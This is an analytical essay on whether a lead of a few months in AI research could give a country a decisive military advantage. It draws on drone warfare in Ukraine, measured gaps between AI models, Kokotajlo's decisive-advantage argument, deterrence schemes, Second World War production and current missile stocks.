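AI can also help the enemy respond. If it halves both the time between one side's improvements (T) and the time the enemy needs to counter each one (L), that side still holds an advantage for the same share of the time, L/T. But each advantage ends sooner, which leaves less time to use it on the ground.

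### Why neither side broke through

Drones have made the front extremely dangerous. Molloy and The Kyiv Independent both attribute about 80% of battlefield casualties to them, though elsewhere in her study Molloy still credits artillery with the majority. Yet the fighting has mostly worn both armies down. Watling (2025) explains why in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which draws on visits to Ukrainian units for RUSI.

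An attacker traditionally gathers tanks, infantry and engineers at one point, surprises the defenders and breaks through before they can recover. In Ukraine, drones and other sensors usually reveal the preparations, so the defenders can lay mines on the expected route. They then use precise weapons to destroy the vehicles the attack depends on, such as mine-clearing machines. If the attackers still get through, the defenders attack the vehicles bringing them ammunition and fuel. This slows the attack and gives the defenders time to build a new line.

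Ukraine's drones cover a belt about 30 kilometres deep. If a supply truck has a 2% chance of being hit on each kilometre, it has about a 30% chance of completing a 60-kilometre round trip. Halving the risk with better jamming would raise that chance to 55%, but the army would still lose nearly half its trucks on every trip. For almost 90% of trucks to return, the risk would have to fall to 0.2% per kilometre. A modest edge over enemy drones may therefore save many lives without making a deep advance possible.

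Both sides also learned from each other. Watling writes that Russia reduced Ukraine's advantage by imitating its drone tactics. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Russian drone units known as Rubicon now focus on Ukrainian drone control centres. Because Ukraine was short of other weapons and of infantry, it relied more and more on drones, which left Russia with fewer kinds of threats to counter.

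Russia made slow gains after it replaced large assaults with groups of two to five soldiers who slip between Ukrainian positions. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia occupied 31% to 34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024, while its casualties fell from 430,000 to 418,000. If these estimates are right, Russia suffered about a quarter fewer casualties per square kilometre. But Euromaidan Press estimates in another article that the number killed rose from 150,000 to 182,000. Watling thinks Russia could have achieved more with the same means if it had trained its infantry properly and supported them after they got through. By the spring of 2026 Russia's gains had slowed, and a Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that its offensive had achieved "literally nothing".

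Ukraine has instead tried to use its drones against the Russian economy. Molloy reports that Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 oil refineries between January and May 2026 and left nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining capacity out of action. The strikes could eventually decide the war, but they would do so by exhausting Russia, which also depends on how much each side can produce.

### What a larger gap in speed might do

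The best evidence that a larger gap would matter comes from an exercise called Hedgehog. According to press reports from February 2026 that Molloy cites, ten Ukrainians with drones "eliminated" two NATO battalions within half a day. The NATO troops had modern equipment but little experience of fighting under constant observation. Nobody fired real weapons, and the battalions would presumably have changed their behaviour after the first day of a war. Still, the result suggests that years of adaptation can give one side a large advantage over an opponent that hasn't adapted.

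In November 2025, thick fog around the city of Pokrovsk kept drones from seeing much for several days, and Russia attacked with a column of vehicles that Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed. This is rough evidence that a side able to blind the enemy's drones whenever it chose might be able to mass its forces again.

The edge would have to keep the defenders blind for long enough to complete an attack. The Ukrainian units that Watling studied planned operations of about five to ten days to seize a single contested sector. They first searched for the drone crews and guns supporting the defenders, then cut off supplies, and only later sent in troops. An edge that lasts two weeks leaves time for one such operation if the troops are ready when the edge appears, but an edge that the enemy can counter in four days is too short for even one.

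If AI let one side change its radio links and retrain its targeting software every day, while the enemy still needed six weeks to respond, the enemy's jammers would always be out of date and new interceptors would keep bringing down its drones. Once the enemy had too few drones to watch the roads, the faster side's trucks could get through and its attacks would no longer run out of supplies. The enemy would also lose experienced drone crews, which would slow its next response.

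This is plausible even without superintelligence, but the faster side would need enough drones, vehicles and trained infantry to exploit the opening, and the enemy would have to lack a simpler defence. Russia got around years of Ukrainian work on jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, and minefields and unguided artillery work without software updates.

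## How a lead in AI research becomes, or fails to become, a lead in weapons

Ukrainian soldiers could see Russia's cable-guided drones as soon as Russia used them, and engineers copied the drones within a week. An AI model can stay in its developer's data centre for months while rivals guess at what it can do, so a lead in AI might last longer than a lead in drones. But a model can't destroy a tank by itself, so the leader has to turn it into weapons before rivals build or steal a model just as good.

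### How far apart the developers are

The best public measurements of a lead in AI compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about seven points.

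How far open-weight models trail frontier models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

None of these figures measures the gap between the United States and China. Several leading open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but American companies can also release open models, and Chinese companies can keep their best ones private. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, made a more direct comparison when they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their test measures how far a model gets in turning 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The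 Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. This result covers one skill of one Chinese model, so it doesn't show how many months apart the two countries are.

The true gap could be larger than the published one. If the leader keeps each new model private for three months and the follower releases its own at once, a four-month gap between releases is really a seven-month gap. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is.

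### Kokotajlo's thirty years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a lead would have to be to be decisive. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He argued that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he thought, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough when technology moves 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years when it moves 100 times as fast.

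By this reasoning, the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured would equal 30 years of progress at the old pace if progress became 90 times faster, but only a little over three years if it became ten times faster. In his scenario, Kokotajlo compares a six-month lead to 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress, but his assumed speedup of 10 to 100 times would make it equal to only five to 50 years.

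His historical claim is about imaginary wars between countries from different periods, and he says he is not a historian. The claim is also a poor fit for the nuclear age. The United States of 1990 would have beaten the Soviet Union of 1960 in the air, but the Soviets already had nuclear weapons by then.

Kokotajlo thought the leader could stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's public discoveries and keep its own secret. Spies might not erase the lead, since the Soviet Union had agents inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Investors would also let an AI company go for years without a profit, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries. Britain had tried and failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks more secrets than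 one company.

### His correction

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

If a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If public research then speeds everyone up to 1,000 ideas a year, the rival needs less than four months to gain 300, so the leader's advantage in time shrinks by 90% even though none of its secrets have leaked.

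If a decisive advantage takes a 30-year lead when progress runs at 100 ideas a year, the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas. At 1,000 ideas a year, those 3,000 ideas are a three-year lead. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead needed in years but doesn't reduce the number of secret ideas needed, so a leader with 300 has a tenth of what it needs at either speed.

Kokotajlo compares two developers who keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If public research supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas, it acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in metres, but the gap in seconds shrinks.

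For example, public research might give both sides 900 new ideas a year, while the leader finds another 100 in secret and the follower finds 90. If the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, its lead grows to 330 after three years. But the follower gains 990 ideas a year, so it could reach the leader's current position in four months.

Open models may not be catching up with closed ones in hacking skill, even though the gap in months has shrunk by about a third. Using the middle of each range, AISI's estimate of that gap fell from about eight months to five and a half. But its estimate of how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that models can handle to double also fell, from eight months to 4.7. At those rates, closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as open models could in 2025, and about 2.25 times as long in 2026. These figures are rough, and the estimates of the gap and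 the doubling time come from different tests.

### When a leader can escape

A leader keeps its lead from shrinking if it makes enough of the progress itself and keeps that progress secret. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% of the strategically important research would probably be enough if one company had that share at the start of a transition lasting several years.

The table checks this guess for a leader that starts 300 ideas ahead and needs to be 3,000 ahead. The left column gives the share of the leader's new ideas that the leader keeps secret and the follower doesn't match with its own discoveries.

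| Share of new ideas that the follower doesn't match | Time needed if the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year | Time needed at 10,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 3 years | Under 4 months |

Doing 30% of the work is enough for a transition of a few years only if progress is much faster than ten times the old pace. Even at ten times the old pace, a company that does 90% of the work needs three years.

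Leaks lengthen these times. If rivals learn the leader's secrets at a rate of a third per year, a leader that adds 300 secret ideas a year can never get more than about 900 ahead, because at that point it loses secrets as fast as it adds them. If it adds 3,000 a year and the leak rate stays the same, the limit rises to 9,000, and the leader gets 3,000 ahead in a little over a year.

Much therefore depends on whether research speeds up more than spying does. Kokotajlo expects it to, because spies and employees would still be human. After his correction, he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, but he was unsure whether slow leaks would fully offset the shrinkage.

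### AI that improves AI

A single company would be most likely to make most of the progress in AI if its own AI did most of its research. The "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe assumes that automating research in this way would make even a small lead impossible to close.

Whether AI could keep accelerating its own development depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of AI research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress keeps accelerating. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down unless people keep adding researchers and computers. Without those additions, the doublings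 keep getting faster only if each requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

In the accelerating case, a four-month lead becomes an enormous gap in capability. The leader's AI is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower's after one year, twice as capable after three years, and almost 50 times as capable after 47 months. The formula gives infinite capability after 48 months, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips or electricity would have to slow progress before then. Even so, the accelerating case is the best support for Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive.

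But the leader would still have only four months to use this advantage before the follower had the same AI. A research lead can therefore become huge and still be useless to an army that needs two years to field a new weapon.

The evidence that this feedback has begun is thin. Rendall and colleagues think we are arguably seeing its early stages, because AI agents are now crucial to the engineering work at AI companies. This is evidence that AI helps with research, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of research speed. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a research project, and the rest goes to other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

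Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers get diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. Better algorithms might avoid this, but they might also become harder to find. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were very few measurements of AI's effect on science in general and no sound way to project it. Most of the support for a large acceleration comes from forecasts. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the AI experts in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

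### Theft, imitation and rediscovery

A follower that steals the leader's model closes the gap at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would keep out even the most capable states. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and they think a company could not reach level four or five within a few months.

A short lead is easier to protect than a long one. If a rival has a 5% chance of stealing the leader's model each month, the leader has an 81% chance of avoiding theft for four months, but only a 16% chance of avoiding it for three years.

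Whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it and engineers who can improve it. A leader with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies, but how much more research it would get from them is unknown. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, the leader would work only 3.2 times as fast. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how quickly, in an emergency, its government could redirect the computers producing it. A defence ministry could learn more from these figures than from a ranking of models.

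A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the answers the better model gives to ordinary users. This is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on difficult attacks. If so, imitation closes the gap on common tasks faster than on the rare, hard ones that matter most to an attacker. The leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell access to it, and without that income it could eventually lose its lead.

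Some secrets don't last even if nobody steals or copies them. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It kept the method to itself for years, until others published the same idea. Pruet and colleagues think AI could expose more technological secrets this way. A follower whose model is only four months behind might work out the principle of a new weapon soon after the leader does.

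### From the laboratory to the arsenal

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that countries are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly to produce them rapidly.

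Slow procurement doesn't erase a lead if both sides are equally slow, but it limits how much the lead matters. If two countries each need six years to put a new missile into production and then make 20 a month, the one that starts four months earlier will have 80 missiles when the other has none. That could decide a small battle, but probably not a war between major powers. If the new weapon were software, which can be copied at once, the leading country could equip its whole force four months before the other had any.

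Physical tests also make the outcome depend partly on luck. Suppose a missile needs repeated rounds of flight tests, each lasting two months, and each round has a 50% chance of being the last one needed. If one country starts four months, or two rounds, before its rival, the rival still has about a 17% chance of finishing at the same time or earlier.

AI could reduce the number of tests by predicting their results, at least for weapons that resemble older ones. It can't replace every test of a new design, because a simulation may leave out whatever makes the design fail. Armies also have to accept the predictions. An expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials' problem with AI was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information.

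These obstacles are much weaker if AI is "spiky", meaning extraordinarily good in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. Pruet and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example of rapid improvement. A lead there could become a weapon within days, even if the same model did not improve missiles. Weapons that need factories would still depend on how fast a country can expand production.

### Why a rival might attack first

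A country can start a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, even if the rival would never have gained it. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI and can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI's benefits come gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If they come abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the weaker country than war.

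Suppose the leader's rival is considering an attack to avoid being dominated. Let q be the chance that the leader will dominate the rival if it doesn't attack, D the damage this would do to the rival, p the chance that an attack would prevent it, and A what the rival would lose by attacking. In this simplified calculation, an attack makes sense if p × q × D is greater than A. If D is 100, A is 20 and p is 50%, the rival attacks if it thinks q is above 40%. It might put q at 5% if it expects gradual progress and at 60% if it expects an abrupt jump, so its decision depends on a forecast that experts disagree about.

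Nuclear weapons raise A, the cost of attacking. If the threat of retaliation raises it to 60, the rival shouldn't attack even if it is certain that the leader will dominate it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were obviously improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a war there more likely.

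In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", a plan to prevent the race by threatening attack. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each power would sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Since every power would expect this, none would start such a project.

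Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the plan could only delay superintelligence. An attacker who destroys a large data centre doesn't destroy the knowledge of better algorithms. If each year's improvements in algorithms halved the number of chips needed, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years, and inspectors and spies would have far more trouble finding it.

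The plan could also become more dangerous as security improves. A follower has less reason to destroy the leader's model if it can steal it, and doesn't need missiles if it can sabotage the project secretly. If the leader blocks both theft and covert sabotage, bombing is the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes the decisive model is inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't rule out deterrence, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

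Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could instead reassure its rivals. They point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival thinks each of these is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, q is 51% and the rival attacks in the example above. If reassurance lowers the probability of the third to 50%, q falls to 32% and the rival waits.

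Such promises are hard to make believable. A penalty that would restrain the United States now might no longer do so once AI had made the country far richer and stronger, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work if it only has to keep a rival from attacking until that rival catches up. A lead of a few months would make this easier, if both sides believe the lead will stay that short.

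## Production against quality: Germany in the Second World War and missile stocks today

A lead of a few months can run out before a war ends. The longer the war lasts, the more its outcome depends on industrial depth, the capacity to replace losses and expand output. In the Second World War, Germany fielded several weapons that were individually better than their Allied equivalents, but it lost to countries that built several times as much.

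### What each side built

The Allied figures below combine the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, although the first two didn't enter the war against Germany until 1941. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume.

| Year | Aircraft, Germany | Aircraft, Allies | Tanks and similar vehicles, Germany | The same, Allies | Submarines, Germany | Merchant ships, Allies (gross tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
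| 1940 | 10,800 | 31,700 | 1,900 | About 4,500 | About 50 | About 1 million |
| 1941 | 11,800 | 62,100 | 3,600 | About 15,500 | About 200 | About 2 million |
| 1942 | 15,600 | 96,900 | 5,500 | About 58,000 | About 240 | About 7 million |
| 1943 | 25,500 | 146,400 | 11,600 | About 61,000 | About 280 | Over 14 million |
| 1944 | 39,800 | 163,000 | 19,000 | About 51,000 | About 230 | About 13 million |

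Germany more than tripled its aircraft output between 1941 and 1944, but the Allies still built four times as many aircraft in 1944. Some American output went to the war against Japan, so the ratio overstates what Germany faced. On the other hand, the table counts a four-engined bomber the same as a small trainer, and the Allies built far more heavy bombers.

Submarines and other attackers sank nearly 8 million tons of merchant shipping in 1942, slightly more than Allied yards built. In 1943 they sank just over 3 million. Better escorts explain much of that drop, but Allied yards built so many ships in 1943 that the merchant fleet would have grown by more than 6 million tons even if losses had stayed at the 1942 level.

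### The Tiger and the Type XXI

The Tiger heavy tank first fought near Leningrad in late summer 1942. Its gun could destroy most Allied tanks from distances at which they couldn't penetrate its front armour. It cost about 250,000 Reichsmarks without its weapons, nearly two and a half times as much as the Panzer IV, Germany's standard medium tank. Germany built about 1,900 Tigers of all types, or 4% of its wartime armoured vehicles. In 1944, roughly two thirds of the Tigers in the field were usually fit to fight, about the same as for the Panzer IV. The newer Panther was much less reliable at first. Germany sent about 200 Panthers to the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, and after a few days only about 40 were still running.

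Tiger battalions claimed to have destroyed nearly 10,000 enemy tanks while losing about 1,700 of their own, a ratio of almost six to one. Such claims are usually too high, as those of Sabre pilots were in Korea. But even if every claim were true, the Tigers would have destroyed only about 5% of the tanks the Allies built from 1941 to 1944. The Tiger may have been worth its price, but it couldn't make up for Germany's shortage of everything else.

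The Type XXI submarine was a larger technical advance. Older German submarines could reach about seven knots underwater, and only briefly. The Type XXI carried far more batteries and could reach about 17 knots, faster than most convoys. Each one cost nearly 6 million Reichsmarks.

To save time, Germany ordered mass production without first testing a prototype. Inland steel firms built the hulls in sections for shipyards to weld together, and many sections didn't fit. Allied bombers then hit the yards, and mines disrupted training in the Baltic. The navy commissioned 118 of the submarines at a cost of about 700 million Reichsmarks. Only two left on combat patrols before the war ended, and neither sank a ship.

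Other navies copied the design after the war, so Germany's lead was real. If the submarines had arrived a year earlier, they would probably have sunk many ships. But to offset Allied shipbuilding in 1944, German forces would have had to sink about 1.7 times as much shipping as in 1942, their best year.

### Where Tooze and O'Brien disagree

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Germany's economy was too small for the war Hitler chose. It was short of oil, steel, food and workers, and Hitler attacked when he did partly because he expected American production to leave him further behind. Tooze emphasizes the role of the Soviet Union, which produced more weapons than Germany in 1942 despite having lost much of its industrial territory. In his account, the Red Army had halted Germany before most American output reached the fighting.

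Phillips Payson O'Brien, a historian of strategy, thinks the great land battles mattered much less. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), he points out that Germany put far more of its industrial effort into aircraft than tanks, and that even the largest tank battles destroyed only a small part of a year's output. He credits British and American air and sea power with winning the war, because it destroyed weapons before they reached combat. Bombers hit factories, fuel plants and railways, and Germany lost thousands of aircraft in accidents as it rushed poorly trained pilots to the front.

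The two historians disagree partly because they count different things. Most German soldiers killed in battle died fighting the Soviet Union, while much of Germany's most expensive equipment went into the war against Britain and the United States. Both historians think bombing badly damaged German arms production, and both attribute the outcome mainly to resources rather than to the quality of particular weapons.

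O'Brien's argument also limits what we can conclude from production figures. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year, but by then it lacked enough fuel and trained pilots to use them. Factories give a country an advantage only if it can protect them and has the supplies and people to use what they make.

### Attrition with replacements

In most of the earlier examples of attrition, neither side replaced its losses. Suppose instead that one side loses 20 units for every 100 it destroys, an exchange ratio of five, and builds ten units a month while its opponent builds 100. If it destroys 100 a month, it shrinks by ten a month while its opponent stays the same size. If it destroys only 50 a month, it stays the same size but its opponent grows by 50 a month.

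A side can hold steady while its opponent shrinks only if its exchange ratio is higher than the ratio of the opponent's output to its own, which in this example means higher than ten. The Allies built about ten times as many tanks as Germany in 1942, so even the Tiger battalions' claimed ratio would have been too low for Germany to keep up indefinitely against all the Allies.

A side with smaller factories can still win if it wins quickly. Suppose it starts with 200 units and builds 10 a month, while its opponent starts with 500 and builds 100 a month. If the smaller side destroys 300 units a month and loses 60, the opponent's force is gone in two and a half months, and the smaller side has 75 units left. If it destroys only 120 a month with the same losses, the opponent would last 25 months, but the smaller side runs out of units after four. To win before then, it has to destroy more than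 225 a month.

### France in 1940

France lost before its factories could affect the result. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. At its average rate for the year, Germany would have built about 220 tanks in that time, less than a tenth of the number it started with.

French factories built 2,113 aircraft in 1940 before the collapse. The air force lost 892 from the start of the war to the ceasefire, including those lost in accidents, so France was building aircraft more than twice as fast as it was losing them.

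Germany didn't win through generally superior weapons either. France and Britain had at least as many tanks, and many French tanks had better armour. Germany had more modern aircraft at the front, put radios in nearly all its tanks, and concentrated its armoured divisions for an attack through the Ardennes, where France had left weak forces. Tooze sees the plan as a gamble that could easily have failed.

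The victory over France also shows how completely an opponent must collapse before its industrial depth stops mattering. Britain lost most of its army's heavy equipment but still had its factories, its navy and the protection of the Channel, and in 1940 it built about 15,000 aircraft to Germany's 10,800. In 1941, Germany again counted on a quick victory, this time over the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union survived the first winter, which gave its factories time to replace its enormous losses.

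A short lead in AI could therefore be decisive without any advantage in production if it brought victory as quickly as Germany's attack on France did. A cyberattack that opened the way for an invasion might do this. If the defender kept fighting, the attacker would also need factories.

### Interceptors in the war with Iran

Patriot and THAAD interceptors are missiles that destroy incoming missiles, and the United States has no good substitute for them on land. During Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, according to Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026). Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war* gives a lower figure of 92, which is still nearly a year's production.

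Patriot batteries defending the Gulf states used far more in the 2026 war, firing 943 interceptors in its first four days, according to Globes. That is about 236 a day, while factories were making fewer than two a day. The table combines CSIS stock estimates, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2026) and Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem*, with production plans from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

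| Interceptor | US stock before the war | Left in late July 2026 | Recent output per year | Planned output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3 versions) | About 2,330 | 759 to 827 | About 620 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 452 | 234 to 278 | 96 | 400 |

In five months, the United States used about two and a half years' output of Patriots and two years' output of THAAD interceptors. The stocks are secret, so these are estimates from public documents. The *New York Times* reported that just under 1,700 Patriots were left, according to the Egyptian site El Balad. That count may include older Patriots, but they would probably explain only part of the difference.

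About half of the newest Patriots go to allies, according to *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Park and Mark Cancian for CSIS. With its share of 310 a year, the United States would need about five years to replace 1,500 Patriots, or about two and a half if it kept the entire output. Park and Cancian expect Patriot and THAAD stocks to take at least three years to recover.

More money increases missile stocks only slowly. Park and Cancian describe an order for JASSMs, which are air-launched cruise missiles. The Pentagon takes six months to sign the contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the last arrives 11 months after that, for a total of 53 months. Even if AI made contracting instant, the order would still take 47 months. To make a large difference, AI would have to shorten the wait for parts and production. According to Gulf News, solid rocket motors are the biggest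 constraint.

Earlier orders can matter more than emergency spending. American forces fired similar numbers of JASSMs and Tomahawks. But the Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so Park and Cancian expect those stocks to recover in several months to a year. The Pentagon had bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year, and those stocks won't recover until late 2030.

Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published by CSIS, reports that interception rates were high and that Iranian attacks could not diminish American and allied operations. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, also from CSIS, concludes that the United States has enough munitions left for any plausible fighting with Iran, and that the main risk is a later war with China.

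Experts disagree about how serious that risk is. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026) cites a warning from the Council on Foreign Relations that the arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Park and Cancian are less pessimistic, because China has no recent combat experience and American forces have a great deal. But two months before the war with Iran, the army's chief of staff had already warned of a shortage lasting until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Better weapons kept American losses down, but using them depleted the stocks that a longer war would require.

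### American and Chinese factories

The United States had the world's largest manufacturing industry in 1941, but China's is now the largest. China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing by value added and the United States for about 17%. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

The gap is largest in shipbuilding. In 2023, a US Navy briefing put the capacity of Chinese yards at about 23 million tons a year and that of American yards at less than 100,000, a ratio of about 230 to one. Most of the Chinese capacity is for merchant ships, so the ratio doesn't mean China can build 230 times as many destroyers. American yards still build excellent nuclear submarines, though more slowly than the Navy wants. But a country with large commercial yards has more docks, welders and steel suppliers to turn to in a long war.

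China also leads in small drones. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year, which might last only a few days in a war like the one in Ukraine. It wanted at least a million within two to three years.

These comparisons leave out America's allies. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships not built in China, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together have a larger manufacturing output than China. Britain and the Soviet Union also depended on allies for supplies in the Second World War. But South Korean and Japanese shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles, and both countries might choose to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

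### Could AI build the factories?

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve the production problem. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by telling an inexperienced mechanic through an earpiece which bolt to loosen. The essay estimates that workers could become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that twice as many people could do manual work. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which the essay rounds to ten. The result depends heavily on these guesses. If each gain were half as large (multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 1.5), output would rise only 4.5-fold.

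In the second stage, robots build more robots and factories. According to the essay, the whole system should be able to double about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage is much more speculative and relies on nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build things from the molecular scale up.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar rate for the second stage. He uses standard data on how much steel, power and machinery American industries need from each other to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if it no longer needed human labour. He finds that output could double roughly every year.

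A single industry can grow this fast. American aircraft output rose from about 2,100 planes in 1939 to 85,900 in 1943, doubling every nine months on average, partly by taking workers, materials and car factories from other uses. An entire economy can't grow by taking resources from its own industries, so the American economy as a whole grew far more slowly.

Current industries are also much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. American manufacturers employ nearly 13 million people. If one robot working around the clock could replace three workers, making enough robots to replace them all would take more than eight years at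 500,000 a year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

The plan to raise Patriot missile production from 620 in 2025 to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030 also implies a doubling time of about three years. That is the planned pace with large contracts and an urgent need, but without anything close to superintelligence.

Energy and materials would become harder to get as output grew. After five yearly doublings, an economy would produce 32 times as much. If US electricity use grew in proportion, the country would need more than four times what the whole world generates today. But AI could find ways to use less, and a military build-up wouldn't need to expand everything equally. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that raw-material scarcity isn't a hard barrier and that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing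 economy. Such infrastructure could shorten building times, but someone still has to open the first mines and power stations, and existing industry matters most at that stage.

Binder's argument seems sound as an estimate of what a fully automated economy might eventually do, but it is much weaker evidence about the first few years, when people and robots would still be building that economy.

### If the leader in AI has fewer factories

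The country that leads in AI would start its industrial explosion first, but a rival that leads in manufacturing would start from a higher level of output. Suppose the rival's initial output is R times the AI leader's, and each country's output doubles every T years once it has the necessary AI. The AI leader then needs a head start of T × log₂R years to catch up before the rival begins to grow at the same rate.

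China's manufacturing output is about 1.7 times America's. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times as many as American factories did. The table uses these two ratios and the shipbuilding ratio as values of R.

| Doubling time | Growth from a four-month head start | Head start needed to close a 1.7-fold gap | Ninefold gap | 230-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
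| 3 years | 8% | 2.3 years | 9.5 years | 24 years |
| 1 year | 26% | 9 months | 3.2 years | 8 years |
| 3 months | 150% | 2.3 months | 9.5 months | 2 years |

If manufacturing output doubled every year, a four-month lead in AI would not be enough for the United States to match China's total. That would take a lead of about nine months, and gaining the kind of superiority that wins wars would take a much longer one. If output doubled every three months, a four-month lead would be enough to pass China overall, though not in ships if each industry grew at the same rate. In practice, the United States would put more of its new capacity into the industries where it was furthest behind.

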